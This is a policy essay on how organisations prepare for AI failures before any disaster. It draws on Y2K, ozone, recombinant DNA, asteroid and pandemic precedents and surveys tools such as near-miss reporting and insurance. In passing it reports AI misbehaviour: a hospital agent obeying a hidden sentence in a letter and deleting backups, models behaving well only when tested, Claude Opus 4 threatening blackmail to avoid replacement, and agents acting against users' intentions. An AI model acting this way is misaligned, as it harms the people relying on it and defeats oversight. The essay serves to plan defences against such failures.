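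Fixing a system after it fails works only if someone notices the failure. Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded, and sent them back. But a computer used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

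The repairs were probably worthwhile for systems like that one and excessive for many others. The research firm IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion and considered $70 billion of it unnecessary, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. New Zealand's Y2K commissioner objected that IDC had based its conclusion on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which relied less on technology.

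Quiggin argues that managers overspent because they had little to gain by saving money and a lot to lose if a computer failed. American juries were likely to punish anyone who had ignored a known risk, and in 1998 most managers could expect to be in the same job when the date changed. Managers who skip a defense against an AI failure usually face the opposite incentive, because they may have left before anything goes wrong.

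### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured such a loss. The ban cost manufacturers little because they could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. The government still allowed CFCs in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace.

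The next international step, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, was also modest. It provided for research and monitoring, but IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that it contained no controls on CFCs. In May, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

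IISD says that the Antarctic ozone hole spurred governments to agree to the Montreal Protocol. But Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the protocol "was not a response to harmful developments or events". Scientists did not prove that CFCs were helping to cause the hole until March 1988, six months after the signing, and Benedick says governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. Negotiators could still have been alarmed by the hole before its cause was proved.

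The ozone hole was a precursor because it showed damage to the ozone layer before the predicted wave of cancers. When governments had only theory to go on, they limited CFCs where that was easiest and agreed to study the remaining uses. They accepted expensive controls only after they saw the hole, but without waiting for people to get sick.

Governments worked to make the Montreal Protocol's controls on CFCs acceptable. American officials used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to help persuade skeptical companies that the threat was real, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Falkner (2005) considers business support for regulation a key part of the treaty's success. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which reduced what a country could gain by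 letting others bear the cost.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to another's. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. Nobody had fallen ill, and the group had no legal power, but researchers appear to have complied.

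In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how work on recombinant DNA could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger, so riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH funded much of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the guidelines, but private companies did not have to follow them.

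Historians such as Susan Wright and Charles Weiner have criticized the scientists for keeping the question narrow. The organizers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and most participants were biologists who wanted their work to continue. But a meeting of less than four days could hardly have settled those subjects too, and the public did take part in decisions about safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier local experiments for several months, and a panel of residents then recommended letting them proceed with a few extra safeguards.

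The danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The pause was still a good example of keeping options open, because it delayed some experiments by months, whereas nobody could have recalled a dangerous microbe after it had spread. It was also easier to accept because rival laboratories were asked to stop at the same time.

### Asteroids

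Asteroids have struck the Earth many times, but no large one has in recorded history. Astronomers estimate from craters and telescope surveys that an object at least a kilometer wide hits about once every 500,000 years. If such an impact killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 2,000 deaths a year. Yet its yearly probability is a fifth of the 1-in-100,000 minimum that British risk planners used.

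In July 1994, astronomers watched more than 20 pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The impacts were visible through ordinary telescopes and harmed no one, but they drew Congress's attention to asteroids as a disaster on Earth might have. Congress had already shown some interest, and NASA had produced a plan for a search at its request in 1992. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years. It met the goal a few years late and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

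The search for dangerous asteroids cost only a few million dollars a year at first, and it was useful whether or not it found a threat, because it would either show that an asteroid was harmless or give governments years to deflect it. In September 2022, NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid that posed no threat. The crash shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

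DART, which cost about $325 million, came after an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's yearly spending on the asteroid threat had already risen from $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012, so the explosion did not start the program, but it probably helped later work get funding. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020. NASA missed that target by a wide margin because smaller objects are harder to see and finding them takes more expensive telescopes.

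### Pandemics before 2020

Officials had far better evidence for pandemics than for any of these other dangers. Influenza had caused several pandemics, and the SARS coronavirus had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a new influenza virus that travelers brought from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states received inconsistent advice about closing schools, and the country lacked the money and supplies it would have needed.

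The new coronavirus appeared about four months after the exercise ended, too soon for officials to fix much. But some gaps were years old. The national stockpile had given out about 85 million respirator masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government had not replaced most of them. New Zealand's government and businesses likewise did little about the 2015 warning from Dennis's team. Day and Dennis suggest that the Ebola outbreak that prompted the warning seemed remote to leaders who had never lived through a pandemic.

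Preparedness scores were not much help in predicting how countries would fare in the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries, and both had high death rates in 2020. A 2022 comparison of 177 countries in The Lancet found no meaningful link between such rankings and infection rates, but people's trust in their government and in one another did predict fewer infections. The rankings may still have some value, since Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2023 that better-ranked countries had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and unreported deaths.

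South Korea, ranked ninth, had prepared after a traveler brought home MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. That outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then strengthened its disease-control agency, gave investigators wider powers to trace patients' movements, and created a way to approve new tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, with only a few confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop coronavirus tests and approved the first within about a week. By the end of the year South Korea had recorded about 17 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with more than 1,000 in the United States.

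The two countries also differed in other ways, including border controls, mask use and public cooperation. South Korea is still a good example of a warning shot that worked. Officials elsewhere could read about the MERS outbreak, but few had been blamed for one. In the flood and insurance studies, too, people learned most from events that had affected them directly.

### What the cases have in common

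| Case | What people knew | Who paid | Who was responsible | Deadline or visible stand-in | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | The cause, which they could test | Mostly computer owners | Each owner, pressed by auditors and governments | A fixed date, and clock tests | Repaired or replaced critical systems |
| Ozone | A theory, then a measured loss | Makers and users of CFCs | Governments and a few producers | The ozone hole, from 1985 | Banned easy uses, then cut production |
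| Recombinant DNA | A plausible danger | Researchers and their funders | Scientists, then the NIH | Neither | Paused, then set graded rules |
| Asteroids | A rough frequency | Mostly American taxpayers | NASA | The impacts on Jupiter | Searched, then tested deflection |
| Pandemics, United States | Past outbreaks | Governments and hospitals | Many agencies, states and hospitals | An exercise few people saw | Wrote plans but left shortages |
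| Pandemics, South Korea | Its own outbreak | Mostly the government | A stronger national agency | The 2015 outbreak | Prepared testing and tracing |

In four of the five successful cases, someone with money or authority had a definite job to do, and people could start with steps that demanded little of them or that their competitors also had to take. Responsibility for a pandemic in the United States was much more scattered. A visible stand-in for the disaster helped in three of those four cases, but the recombinant DNA scientists prepared without one. South Korea, the fifth case, prepared only after a deadly outbreak of its own, so its success does not help explain why people prepare without first suffering a disaster. Certainty about the danger does not explain who prepared, since the recombinant DNA scientists acted on a guess while American health officials neglected pandemics, which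 had happened repeatedly. A deadline was not necessary either, since only Y2K had one.

These patterns could easily be coincidences. Suppose a historian looks for ten features, each with an even chance of appearing in any given case. The chance that a particular feature appears in all four cases is 1 in 16, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 48%. The cases are also famous because people prepared. A fair test would need a list of predicted dangers drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, including those that people ignored without suffering harm.

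### How to tell whether prevention worked

When people prepare for a disaster and none happens, the outcome is almost useless as evidence of whether the danger was real. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Y2K would have caused a disaster without repairs, and that the repairs were 95% likely to prevent it. After a quiet New Year, the observer should still put the chance at about 49%. A quiet New Year in an unprepared country would be much more informative. If a real danger would have left such a country unharmed only 20% of the time, the observer should lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. The argument over Italy matters for this reason, and it depends on how much repair work Italians had actually done.

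Researchers can find better evidence in other ways. The clock tests showed directly what some computers would have done, and unrepaired systems showed what happened when the date arrived. After the NIH relaxed its guidelines, years of laboratory work under the weaker rules produced no known outbreak. For ozone, scientists can measure the chlorine in the atmosphere and calculate how much there would have been without the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the controls will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That number depends on assumptions about how much CFC use would have grown, but the chemistry behind it is well understood.

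Without evidence that preparation prevented a disaster, success can make the warning look foolish. The historian Zachary Loeb said in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024) that when people do what a crisis requires, they often remember it afterward "as being a joke". Governments made this more likely by not evaluating their own preparations. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on Y2K and published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

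### What new AI failures share with these cases

Some AI failures closely resemble the Year 2000 problem. The hospital's tester can put a hidden sentence in a letter and watch the agent delete a copy of the backups, much as Chrysler's engineers changed a clock and watched the doors lock. The managers also know that removing the agent's permission to delete files would partly fix the problem. Before approving the hospital's accounts, auditors could press the managers to make this change by asking whether the hospital could recover its records. The forum post *Y2K* goes further and presents the whole Year 2000 episode as successful practice for AI alignment.

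In a short blog post, *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) points out that Y2K had a deadline and a known fix. Nobody wanted two-digit dates to break bank software, whereas companies are deliberately making AI more powerful and more autonomous. These objections to the Y2K comparison are strongest for loss of control, where researchers do not yet know how to make a capable model reliably safe. Testing is also harder because some AI models can tell when someone is testing them and could behave well only during the test, which a computer in 1998 could not do.

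Few companies build the most advanced AI models, just as few made CFCs, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate and enforce. But DuPont could sell another product in place of CFCs, while an AI developer that delays a model to make it safer may have nothing else to sell and can lose customers to a competitor in the meantime. The biologists' pause is a closer precedent for restraint among rivals, but a public agency that funded much of the field supported it. Private investors fund most advanced AI, and no single funder can enforce a pause.

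Developers do have one kind of deadline, the release of their next model. Anthropic had its stronger protections against biological weapons ready when it launched Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether the model needed them. Tying a defense to a launch gives engineers a date to work toward and managers a reason to fund the work. But a launch is a weaker deadline than January 1, 2000 was for Y2K repairs, because a developer can postpone the launch or leave the defense until afterward. A developer that uses its models internally can also run into the danger long before the launch.

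## Tools that can stand in for a missing incident

Engineers preparing for the year 2000 could set a system's clock forward and watch it stop. For many AI failures, nobody can run such a convincing test, and even a convincing test gives a company little reason to act if people outside it would bear the loss. Other industries have tools for both problems. Those industries adopted several of the tools only after a disaster, but AI developers and governments could adopt them before one.

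### Reporting near misses

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The investigation revealed how little information the industry shared. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that the government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

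People who cause a near miss have good reason to keep quiet, since they could lose their licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, therefore has NASA collect reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, because NASA has no power to punish them. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the person's name, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and alerts the FAA to urgent dangers. Only reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the names attached.

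The FAA has promised not to use the other reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person wrote to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers inadvertent mistakes by people with no other violation in the past five years. It doesn't cover accidents or actions that show incompetence. Pilots who have just made a mistake therefore have a selfish reason to report it. NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training site, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

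It is harder to show that airlines learn from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied the question in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), when American airlines had cut the risk to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers, leaving few accidents to learn from. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. Dillon and Tinsley also ran the Mars rover experiment.

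In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes there from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, or about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025).

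Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that local controllers had recommended changes and the FAA had not acted on them. Nobody with the power to move the helicopter route was studying the reports of the danger.

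AI has the beginnings of an incident record but no comparable legal protection for people who report incidents. METR's report on agents inside four leading companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR depended on the companies' voluntary participation. California protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but that would not help a hospital technician who unplugged a cable just in time and fears being blamed for connecting the agent wrongly.

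### Estimating how close a near miss came

Even a technician who reports an event honestly may not know how close it came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates this for events at nuclear power plants through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. A review committee recommended such analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

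NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Plants must report certain failures and shutdowns. A contractor screens the reports for a list of warning signs and drops about 85%. For the rest, analysts ask what else would have had to go wrong for the reactor core to suffer damage. They then use a computer model of the plant to estimate the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the chance of it given what had already happened. The program generally counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million. If it was at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC reports the event to Congress.

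In August 2020, a windstorm cut all the power lines to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Two diesel generators started and kept the cooling systems running until workers restored outside power about 25 hours later. Nobody was hurt. The NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) analyzes what could have followed. In the most likely route to core damage, both generators fail, both high-pressure water pumps fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

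The loss of outside power gets a probability of 1, because it happened. So does the failure to restore it within 30 minutes. The analysts also estimated a 2% chance that operators would let the water in the reactor rise too high, which could flood and disable both pumps. If we treat that mistake as the only way to lose the pumps, and assume nobody could repair a generator in time, a 1.15% chance of both generators failing gives the NRC's figure for the whole chain:

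1 × 1 × 0.0115 × 0.02 = 0.00023, or 2.3 in 10,000

This chain accounted for about 35% of the risk. With the other chains included, the average estimate was 8 in 10,000, with a range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. The plant also had portable generators and pumps, which American plants had to acquire after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Without them, the chance during the storm would have been about ten times higher, well above the threshold for reporting to Congress.

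The NRC then examined eight other plants with different designs and found no need for emergency orders. A year after the storm, it sent every plant operator a nonbinding notice describing ways to reduce the risk, such as a second source of cooling water for the generators (NRC, 2021).

Counting precursors can mislead, because a few matter much more than the rest. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 plant reports that led to 24 closer analyses, and it lists ten precursors for the year. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but the industry made many other changes after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much this program contributed.

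The hospital could do a rough version. Suppose its agent obeys a hidden sentence and renames a folder. That step has now happened, so its probability is 1. The managers might guess a 5% chance that the next such sentence is destructive, a 50% chance that the agent can reach the backups, an 80% chance that nobody stops it and a 10% chance that the offline copy fails. Multiplying these gives a 2 in 1,000 chance that all four happen. Without an offline copy, the chance would be 2 in 100.

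Those numbers are guesses, whereas the NRC has decades of records of how often generators fail to start. The plants it regulates also change little from year to year, while the hospital's vendor may replace the model in the spring. No chain includes a route to disaster that nobody has thought of. Managers can still use a guessed chain to see which safeguard they depend on most, and it keeps them from dismissing the renamed folder as a harmless quirk. No AI regulator appears to run a program of this kind.

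### Reporting rules that don't wait for harm

European and Californian reporting duties mostly begin only after someone has been harmed, so regulators will miss many precursors. Ortega (2025) suggests a different definition of an incident in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. Before releasing an advanced model, its developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model is safe enough, with specific claims and evidence for each. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its agent ignored instructions in documents, an incident would occur if the agent followed one to rename a folder.

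The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could help contain the problem, examine the model and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega takes these powers from American practice in nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research.

The definition is elegant, but developers would write their own cases, and vague claims are hard to weaken. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes, however, that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

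*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One comes from global health, where a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The AI equivalents are a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, someone stealing a model, and a developer losing control of one. Another criterion groups small incidents that share a cause, as European rules already require banks to do. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual fake images an hour. Each image might rate as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe.

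Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten cases they picked themselves. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Discarding it may be correct for a system concerned with international emergencies, but would be alarming in a national one. Because the cases were handpicked, the exercise can reveal gaps in the criteria but not how many real warnings the criteria would miss.

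A low reporting threshold can also bring in more reports than an agency can analyze. The NRC can screen 165 reports a year carefully, but an AI agency that asked for a report on every weakened claim might receive thousands. The FAA's record at Reagan airport suggests that warnings can be missed when nobody has time to analyze the reports.

### Demonstrations, exercises and stress tests

People tend to neglect a failure when they have no example to recall, and a demonstration can give them one. In the Aurora test of March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory attacked a 27-ton diesel generator through its computer controls. They repeatedly disconnected it from the power grid and reconnected it when the two were out of step, so that each reconnection wrenched the machine. Within minutes the generator was shaking, pouring smoke and beyond use. CNN showed the video that September,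 and viewers could see that an attacker might destroy heavy equipment as well as switch it off.

Not all utilities acted quickly to protect themselves. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid advised them about the flaw in 2007 and had to send another alert in 2010. A doubtful utility manager could fairly object that the researchers owned the generator, understood its controls and had all the time they needed, so the test did not show how likely a real attacker was to succeed.

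AI developers hear the same objection. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Critics said the testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

Tests are more persuasive when they run on the doubters' own equipment. When a test locked the doors at Chrysler's assembly plant, managers could hardly dismiss the setting as unrealistic. The hospital's tester should therefore use an exact copy of the hospital's systems and let the vendor inspect the setup beforehand. Better still, the vendor and the managers could write down in advance which result would make them delay the launch.

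Exercises test people instead of machines. The American pandemic exercise of 2019 found serious gaps but gave nobody the money or the duty to close them. Bank stress tests can do more because regulators can require banks to act on the results. In 2009, American regulators calculated how the 19 largest banks would fare in a deeper recession and required ten of them to raise about $75 billion.

A badly built stress test can do harm by reassuring people. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies, used a stress test and still described both as adequately capitalized in July 2008, two months before the government took them over. An AI company that passes an easy test might likewise become less careful than one that never took it.

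Leading AI developers now routinely test their models for dangerous abilities. It is unknown how often hospitals or banks rehearse the failure of an AI agent.

### Promises made in advance

Managers deciding in the middle of a race can usually find a reason to carry on. An if-then commitment, like those in the frontier safety frameworks, lets them decide in advance, at a calmer time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody then has to predict when the danger will arrive. The best evidence that this works in AI is Anthropic's early use of its level 3 protections against biological weapons.

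The most damaging evidence against such commitments also comes from Anthropic, which later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company revised a promise because it learned something or because keeping it had become hard. Developers set widely different thresholds, and outsiders can't reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes, as part of a "Scenario Response Registry", that companies deposit money they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $300 million in lost sales and breaking it would cost $50 million in reputation. A company that cared only about money would break the promise. If it had also deposited $260 million, breaking the promise would cost $310 million, so it would keep it.

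A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel would write a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps, such as a hospital expecting its vendor to switch off a rogue agent while the vendor expects the hospital to do it. Companies that filed good plans could get lighter regulation or better access to government contracts.

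Mengesha supports this partly with experiments on climate cooperation. Players often invest enough to avoid a catastrophe when they know how much they must jointly contribute. If they don't know the threshold, they stop contributing, even if they would prefer to cooperate, because they no longer expect the others to. Publishing plans might restore some confidence that others will cooperate when the parties cannot agree on how likely a crisis is.

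Mengesha also explains why companies resist binding plans. Staying vague about what they would do gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a fixed trigger takes away their managers' discretion. A trigger that goes off too often also loses credibility. So the companies that most need a binding plan have the least reason to file one voluntarily, and the registry remains a proposal.

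### Planning without a forecast

British planners may leave a danger off their list because nobody can estimate its probability. Capability-based planning, which defense and emergency agencies have used for years, starts instead from what a government would need to be able to do if the danger occurred today. If a model copied itself to rented computers, somebody would have to detect it, some agency would have to take charge, and someone would need the legal power to shut the computers down. Officials can check whether the government has these capabilities without knowing whether the chance of such an event is 1% or 1 in a million.

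Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to four kinds of AI danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this to avoid filling the list with whatever worried them most. In an earlier American effort, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios were largely about terrorism.

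They then listed 65 things a government might need to do. For each scenario, raters judged whether each action would apply, whether officials could take it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and what damage it might do to others. A government can sort the results by its own priorities, for example to find actions that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

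The research team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and puts little weight on the rankings. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most sorting rules. If a fuller study produced the same result, governments could start on those two capabilities without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. The pilot also suggested that governments could improvise more of their response to a biological attack or a cyberattack than to a loss of control.

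Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Making one of them perfect would raise that to just 31%, so a government would have to improve most of them together.

The method still requires some forecasting. A planner who gives every scenario equal weight treats them as equally important, and someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. A capability that helps in many imagined futures could be useless in the one that happens. Britain assessed all 23 of its general response capabilities in 2026, but no government appears to have completed such a study for AI.

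### Liability and required insurance

Better information will not change the behavior of a developer that expects strangers to bear the loss. Liability should help, but it deters less when a company could never pay for the full harm. Some legal scholars would let courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage, and a court finds that the same conduct had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. The court could add $10 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected loss from that risk and is an amount the company can still afford.

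This works only if small incidents come first, so it would not deter a developer whose system was likely to fail catastrophically or not at all. A company might also learn to prevent the small incidents that bring lawsuits without making a large one less likely, which would remove the warnings. The Hawley and Murphy liability bill is simpler but has not become law.

Mandatory insurance would make a company pay every year, whether or not an accident happens. If an insurer charged $10 million a year to a developer with poor monitoring and $4 million to one with good monitoring, a $3 million monitoring system would pay for itself within a year. Trout calls the safety gained through such pressure the insurer's "regulatory effect". Insurers can also inspect their customers, fund safety research, refuse to cover reckless developers, and make customers pay the first part of any loss.

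But insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's pressure outweighs this tendency. He expects it to work best for catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company's customers. Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Some have enforced strict safety codes, while others have charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

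Insurers also struggle to set prices without data on past losses. Covering a possible $1 billion loss should cost about $1 million a year if the chance of it happening that year is 1 in 1,000, but $20 million if the chance is 1 in 50. An insurer could be ruined if it charges too little and would lose customers if it charges too much. Spreading the risk over many customers does not help much when a thousand hospitals use the same model, because one flaw could hit them all in the same week. Unsurprisingly, new standard wording, available from January 2026, lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

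Nuclear power is a precedent for insuring against a danger with no track record. In 1957, before any serious accident at an American power plant, Congress required operators to carry insurance. Private insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a bad accident might cost, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Insurance was possible only because the government took on much of the cost of a worst-case accident, which also gave insurers less reason to worry about one.

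Trout recommends that governments require the few largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to insist on inspections. He would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, because it would be insuring itself. The new laws in California, New York and the EU contain no such requirement.

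### Turning imagined disasters into loss estimates

An underwriter with no past claims to study can still put a price on a detailed hypothetical scenario, and the US government already asks insurers to do this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, it told them to imagine a car bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive cesium, and there was a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

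*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for regularly assessing possible AI catastrophes. It addresses what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that future dangers will resemble past ones. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what might stop them. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the writers start again with what everyone has learned.

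Suppose the underwriters receive three scenarios and put the yearly chance of a $50 million loss at 1 in 1,000, a $1 billion loss at 1 in 5,000 and a $20 billion loss at 1 in 20,000. The expected losses are $50,000, $200,000 and $1 million a year, or $1.25 million in all. An analyst who used only past AI losses of this kind would have put the total at zero. If a second group of underwriters thought the largest loss ten times less likely, the total would fall to $350,000. Decision-makers can then see which disagreement matters most, which may be more useful than the total.

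Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, presumably so that nobody judges how likely their own story is. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague fear often looks less likely once someone has to spell out each step. But psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a bare one, even though each added detail can only lower its probability. Underwriters would need training to resist this bias, and two stories that share a cause must not be counted twice.

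So far, the method is supported by a mathematical model in which adding imagined events gives better estimates than relying on observed events alone. Nobody can check the method's estimates until some of the disasters happen or many years pass without them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

All these tools depend on facts that developers often keep private. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential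 information and ask for delays.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators in a full inquiry should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They might also remove parts of the training data to see which part caused the problem. This is much more access than outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had. A full inquiry could take months.

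An evaluator on site in June might have asked why agents were exchanging messages and who had decided to let the test continue. But OpenAI might not have listened. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

Bank examiners at least have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A company that disliked a report could narrow the next agreement or end it. It could also redact the most useful evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment of its October research. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may soften their criticism without meaning to. The arrangements are only weeks old, and their first real test will come when an embedded evaluator objects to something the company badly wants to do.

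The table rates each tool by how well the evidence shows that it makes organizations act before a disaster.

| Tool | Cause of delay it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected near-miss reporting | People hide close calls or never hear of them | Strong for gathering reports, mixed for acting on them |
| Precursor analysis | A safe outcome hides how close the danger came | Moderate in nuclear power, none in AI |
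| Early reporting triggers | Regulators hear only about actual harm | Weak for AI, with precedents in health and finance |
| Demonstrations and stress tests | People cannot picture the failure | Moderate when doubters see their own systems fail |
| If-then commitments | Pressure at the moment of decision | Mixed, because companies can revise them |
| Disclosed response plans | Nobody knows what the others will do | Weak, from related experiments |
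| Capability-based planning | Nobody can estimate the probability | Established elsewhere, one small pilot in AI |
| Liability and required insurance | Other people bear the loss | Good in theory, mixed in practice |
| "Dark speculation" | Underwriters have no past losses to study | A mathematical model and a terrorism precedent |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders cannot see inside the company | Mixed in banking, too early to judge in AI |
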